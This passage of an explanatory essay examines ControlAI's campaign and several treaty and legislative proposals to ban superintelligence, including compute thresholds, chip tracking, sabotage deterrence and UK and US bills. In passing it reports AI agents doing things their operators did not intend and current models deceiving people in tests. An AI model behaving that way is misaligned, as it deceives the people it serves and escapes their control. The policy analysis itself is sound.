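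When they posted the plan online, a reader asked whether ChatGPT was a found system. It is, as is nearly all modern AI, though traditional software is not. The rule's reach therefore depends on what counts as "improving". If an engineer at an AI company asks a chatbot to fix some training code, the chatbot has helped a little with the next model. Miotti accepts that this is a matter of degree and would leave the hard cases to the courts. AI companies were already using their own models to speed up their engineers in 2024. The more they rely on this, the more a strict rule would hinder them and the less a loose one would prevent. The exemption for chip design is also generous, since better chips make larger training runs cheaper.

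Another reader would have dropped the rule, thinking it either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. But without it, the 20 years would depend almost entirely on the compute limits. Those limits become less effective as algorithms improve, and AI that does AI research would improve algorithms faster.

### An inspectorate and an exempt laboratory

Phase 1's main institution would be an International AI Safety Commission, modeled roughly on the International Atomic Energy Agency's oversight of nuclear material. It would track the world's compute and check that each country enforces the safety rules.

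Miotti thinks a ban could be enforced because AI needs large data centres that use a lot of power, and because very few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Inspectors could start by visiting data centres in person. Later, mechanisms built into the chips could confirm whether a training run has a valid licence. Miotti says the International Atomic Energy Agency works pretty well, but its record is mixed. Its inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, and North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

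Docker told Miotti that some people would find this degree of control over everyone on Earth more frightening than AI. Miotti replied that nobody is allowed to build a nuclear weapon in their backyard either, and that waiting makes things worse. As long as dangerous AI needs a giant data centre, governments can watch a few buildings, but once it can run anywhere, they would have to watch everybody. This is a good argument for acting early, but algorithms keep improving, so early action may only postpone the choice between watching everybody and accepting the danger from AI.

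Countries also need a reason to join, so Miotti and colleagues revive MAGIC in a new form, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). This international laboratory could do research that private companies could not, and would share the results with member countries once it had proved them safe.

Exempting one laboratory from the ban is in tension with Leahy's view that it hardly matters who builds a superintelligence. A commenter on the 2023 treaty saw a dilemma in where to set the threshold. If it is so low that crossing it is certainly harmless, countries will want to cross it for their own projects. If it is high enough that crossing it is dangerous, it is dangerous for MAGIC too. However, the treaty text contains no explicit exemption. It creates an agency to research powerful AI, which could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

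The best argument for the laboratory is that, without competitors, it could go slowly or give up. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends ways to keep those options open in a government-led project. The project's managers would continually assess whether they were on track to control systems smarter than people, and stay ready to abandon the attempt. Staff would have protected channels for dissent and for reporting emergencies. These rules help if the people in charge are willing to hear bad news. But if the laboratory had no rivals, nobody outside it would have the means to check its work, and member governments waiting for benefits would press it for results.

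In Phase 2, scientists would develop a way to measure intelligence and a theory that predicts what an AI will be able to do before anyone trains it. Miotti compares this to temperature, which people could feel long before they could measure it. With such a theory, governments could limit AI's intelligence directly and leave a safety margin, as engineers do with bridges. The aim is "transformative AI" that serves as a tool, not superintelligence. However, anyone who wanted to break the limit could use the same theory to work out how to exceed it.

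### How the treaty could fail in China

In 2025 Apart Research, which organises events for AI safety researchers, held a "red-teaming" sprint in which participants looked for ways that policies could go wrong. One participant examined *A Narrow Path* from the perspective of someone who knows Chinese politics, and found several places where it could break down even if China signed in good faith.

The plan relies on national regulators independent of politicians. In China, regulators answer to the Party and face pressure from ministries, local governments and favoured companies. After a few small concessions, a regulator could end up ignoring a laboratory that was working towards superintelligence.

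Local officials could undermine the treaty too, since they gain from growth and prestige. When Beijing ordered cuts in air pollution between 2013 and 2017, authorities in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors, until the central government sent its own inspectors. Officials might similarly protect an AI company that their province was proud of.

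Companies might cheat on their own, for example by training several models below the threshold and merging them into a much stronger one. This is the least convincing of the scenarios, because merging separately trained models has usually brought only modest gains. Companies seem more likely to buy untracked chips on the grey market.

The participant expected the national government to cause the worst trouble. China has reason to cooperate while it depends on foreign chips, but it will have less to lose by leaving the treaty once it can make its own. *A Narrow Path* deals with states that defect only in Phase 1, after the national rules are in place, whereas the participant wanted rewards and sanctions from the start.

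The proposed fixes are modest. The treaty could require regulators to be competent and open instead of independent, since China's civil nuclear regulators also sit under Party-led ministries yet work with international inspectors. Central inspection teams could bypass local officials. The participant also thought that the United States and the leading AI companies might currently be the bigger obstacle. Most of the weaknesses also exist in America, where companies lobby regulators and states compete for data centres. America is already as self-sufficient as the participant fears China will become.

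### Tracking every chip, or threatening to strike

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, published a more detailed draft agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead it and verify each other's compliance. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same ceiling as in *Taking control*, and require monitoring of training above 10²² FLOP.

The draft deals with better algorithms by restricting research into them. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, training compute tracks ability reasonably well, especially when algorithmic progress is restricted. Restricting research makes a fixed ceiling on training compute last longer, but it requires governments to police research as well as computers, which is much closer to what critics of central control fear. Even with the restrictions,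 the MIRI researchers call their ceiling a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence below it using known methods.

To catch cheats, the parties would find and track a very large share of the world's AI chips as soon as the agreement began. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a cheat who tries to avoid detection by spreading a training run over small, unmonitored sites. The run would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and the treaty would protect any researcher who reported it, so it would be hard to keep secret. It is harder to know what legal data centres are doing, and Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's work, concedes that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

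Proposals differ widely on where to set the compute limit. *Keep the Future Human*, another plan for preventing superintelligence, gives 10²⁷ FLOP as an example. The table shows how long 1,000 H100s would take to reach each threshold.

| Threshold | Above it | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP (Miotti and Wasil's treaty) | Safety rules | 42 minutes |
| 10²² FLOP (MIRI) | Monitoring | 7 hours |
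| 10²⁴ FLOP (Miotti and Wasil; MIRI) | Ban | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (ControlAI) | Licence | 9.5 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (Keep the Future Human) | Ban | 79 years |

The proposed limits differ by a factor of a million, so it seems that nobody knows where the danger begins. A lower limit gives more protection against surprises, but it prevents more useful work and requires monitoring more people.

MIRI's researchers acknowledge that their agreement would give up some beneficial AI and America's lead in the field, hurt industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and open some routes to authoritarian rule. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist.

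A plan from March 2025 is meant to work without that will. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence threatens all the others, because it could lose control of its AI or use it against them. In their view, rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, first by hacking and as a last resort by attacking data centres, and the threat of sabotage should deter anyone from trying.

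Deterrence requires no treaty and very little trust. But each government would have to know how close its rivals were to superintelligence, which would require much of the same monitoring as a treaty would, and a misjudgement could start a war between nuclear powers. Miotti told Docker that forcing a nuclear power to stop is "quite tricky" and that countries should try cooperation first.

A treaty cannot avoid the problem altogether. The 2023 draft lets any country leave on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. If America or China left, sanctions might not bring it back, and the remaining members would have to choose between letting it develop superintelligence and threatening to attack it.

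## Has the campaign changed what governments and companies do?

Governments have to want a treaty before work on one can begin, and *The Compendium* offered little advice on how to persuade them. One reader complained that it called extinction the most important issue in the world, then advised people to post on Twitter and talk to their friends. A co-author admitted that the team had cut a section on how civics, communication and coordination combine to prevent extinction, because they couldn't get the point across in time for the first version.

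### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* begins with campaigners writing policies against superintelligence and its precursors, such as automated AI research. They then brief everyone involved in democratic decisions, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists, and ask each person to take a public position. Any citizen can join by contacting their own representatives.

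In a report on its work in 2025, ControlAI (2026) argues that countries will not accept the sacrifices a ban requires until they understand the danger, and that almost nobody was explaining it to lawmakers when the campaign began. Once enough countries take superintelligence as seriously as nuclear war, they could pass national bans and then enforce an international one with inspections and sanctions. Public support matters because each lawmaker who gives it shows others that they would not be alone. Leahy and Alfour's essay on honesty relied on the same idea.

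ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* criticises rival plans for leaving the hardest part to someone else. For example, groups like METR test models for dangerous abilities, but a company can ignore the results. The criticism also applies to ControlAI, though less strongly, because it has written the law it wants. The backbenchers it has persuaded cannot pass that law if the government objects.

### What 125 signatures are worth

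ControlAI began contacting UK parliamentarians in December 2024, and more than 20 backed its campaign within three months. The total passed 100 in December 2025, according to *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* (Friedman, 2025). It reached 125 by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. By August, ControlAI had briefed over 400 lawmakers in four countries, but it still gave its number of UK supporters as "over 125".

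About half of the lawmakers who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. That is some evidence against another reader of *The Compendium*, who argued in 2024 that people ignore the danger because the case isn't compelling rather than because they haven't heard it. But lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more open to persuasion than those who don't.

Citizens have contributed much less. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which directly produced an estimated five to ten signatures.

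These figures come from lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a comparison with eight other British campaigns. The co-authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest. They conclude that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate, with only about three staff on the job. The result depends on whom one counts. Of the 125, 32 sit in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and roughly half of the other 93 are unelected peers. Counting only MPs removes most of the advantage:

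| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Supporters a year | MPs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months | 94 | 35 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246, of them 192 MPs | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 87 |

ControlAI did start with a much less familiar subject than either of the others.

The statement signed by the 125 warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. It does not call for a ban, and people can support it for different reasons. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, interviewed Luciana Berger, a peer who leads the campaign in Parliament. Berger wants Britain to recognise superintelligence as a threat, but also to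 invest seriously in British AI so that the country isn't left behind. These aims are compatible if the money goes into specialised tools, but investing it in general models would mean joining the race to build superintelligence.

The campaign in Canada goes further and calls for a prohibition. By August, more than 30 lawmakers supported it. ControlAI's only staff member there met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and Miotti and Leahy testified at parliamentary hearings that resulted from the group's work.

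Polls suggest that the public would go further than the British statement. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed about 2,300 British adults for ControlAI, and 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. That autumn the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults, and a combined 64% thought either that superhuman AI should never be developed or that it should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. Both sponsors campaign on the issue, and agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, so neither result shows how many people would base their vote on it.

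### From a signature to a law

Some supporters have done more than sign. ControlAI credits its campaign with two House of Lords debates. Parallel Parliament's transcript *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records one peer urging the government to prevent superintelligence in Britain and champion an international ban.

In March Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, and other MPs tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, which ControlAI helped to draft, would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. MPs had not considered it by early May.

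Sobel introduced a full ban, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, on 8 September. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that ControlAI drafted it. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round human authorities. Offenders could face large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek a global ban. This definition matches campaigners' fears more closely than a compute cap does, but it is harder to apply before anyone has built the system.

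The government refused to back the bill. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that it was exploring narrower measures. Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. They also wanted him to pursue an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Each signature counts for more than one on the earlier statement, because the letter endorses an actual ban. But backbenchers' bills rarely pass without government support, and this one has not become law.

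Ministers have still been paying more attention. On 7 September the AI minister described to Parliament a series of incidents in which AI agents had done things their operators did not intend (Narayan 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed a "power to stop" among the gaps in Britain's safeguards. The next day the Commons chamber held its first debate on regulating advanced AI. Burnham told MPs on 30 November to see the day as "the start of a new conversation about AI". According to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne 2026), Burnham then read from a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models.

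ControlAI had more than 110 British supporters by January 2026, so the summer's incidents can't explain its coalition. The incidents probably do explain much of the government's new interest, since Narayan and Burnham both pointed to evidence from AI developers or testers. ControlAI contributed by having a bill ready, and lawmakers willing to support it, when the incidents came.

### A bill in Washington and speeches at the UN

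In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also ban AI with "precursor" abilities, such as helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people or modifying its own functions. Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before release.

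The ban on precursors may be the strictest part. Some current models have deceived people in tests, so the ban, read literally, could cover products already on sale. Anyone who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The bill is numbered H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate, according to Food & Water Watch's petition *Congress*. It is not law, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), Transformer judged that the Democrats' midterm victories had made strong AI legislation much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

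Present evidence doesn't justify crediting ControlAI with this bill. The group may have had some influence, since by the spring it had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices, but nothing shows that it helped write the text. Insiders at the AI companies were also getting far more attention than any campaign. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Three years earlier, Leahy and Alfour had asked company safety staff to be this candid.

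World leaders discussed AI at the UN General Assembly in the same week. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Neither amounts to a ban, and no evidence connects ControlAI to either.

Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI and told the assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Leahy's case for coordination depends entirely on the belief that nobody can win.

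### What the companies offer instead

Two months later, the leaders of OpenAI, one of the racing companies, proposed limits of their own. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

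They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to each of the $N$ words or word fragments that actually came next, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gave every correct word a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8. A lower score means better prediction.

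Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. That training can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it much better at predicting text. The work is still at an early stage, and the companies don't yet agree on what to limit.

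Even with a perfect measure, the proposal would differ from a ban. Its limits would rise as safeguards improved, so companies could still reach superintelligence, which ControlAI wants the law to forbid. The proposal is closer to a responsible scaling policy that every company adopts at once. Companies could no longer use a reckless competitor as an excuse, but somebody would still have to decide which safeguards were adequate.

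Companies that try to agree among themselves also face a legal problem. The Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The suit partly answers Grace's question about why the leaders don't simply phone one another. It also strengthens the case for legislation, because companies do not form an illegal agreement by obeying the same law.

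### Is a ban winnable?

No country is known to have banned superintelligence, and AI has kept improving throughout the campaign. Narayan cited AI Security Institute tests showing that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, task length grew about ninefold in the 16 months ControlAI took to collect its 125 signatures, and the newest models exceeded that trend.

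The industry also has far better access to decision-makers than ControlAI does. According to lgonza, British ministers held at least 530 meetings with AI companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. These figures somewhat overstate the companies' advantage, since ControlAI was concentrating on backbenchers. But access to ministers still matters, because they turned down Sobel's bill.

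Some critics share ControlAI's fears but don't support the ban it proposes. The Alliance for Secure AI, an American safety group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Others think a ban is hopeless or dangerous. A reader of *The Compendium* pointed out that fewer than a dozen people came to protests by PauseAI, another campaign group, and warned that an unsympathetic reader could take the plans for global governance as a manifesto for world domination.

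In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Miotti responds to the claim that such a treaty is hopeless. He concedes that Washington has little appetite for cooperation and that rivalry with China is tense, but says people were just as pessimistic about nuclear non-proliferation, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That record supports deterrence better than prohibition, since more countries still acquired the bomb. His stronger evidence is that governments have already intervened. The Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which forced the company to disable the model for everyone. The episode shows that a government can halt a product quickly, but Anthropic has since released newer models, so a government may not want such a halt to last long.

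Like Leahy, Miotti thinks no country, China included, would gain from building superintelligence. If one tried anyway, treaty members could use export controls and sanctions against it. He stresses that Western countries and like-minded democracies control most of the supply chain for advanced chips.

Washington already uses its control over advanced chips to stay ahead of China. In November it began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Chinese leaders who have watched America use chip controls to win the AI race will want proof that it would use the same controls to end the race under a treaty.
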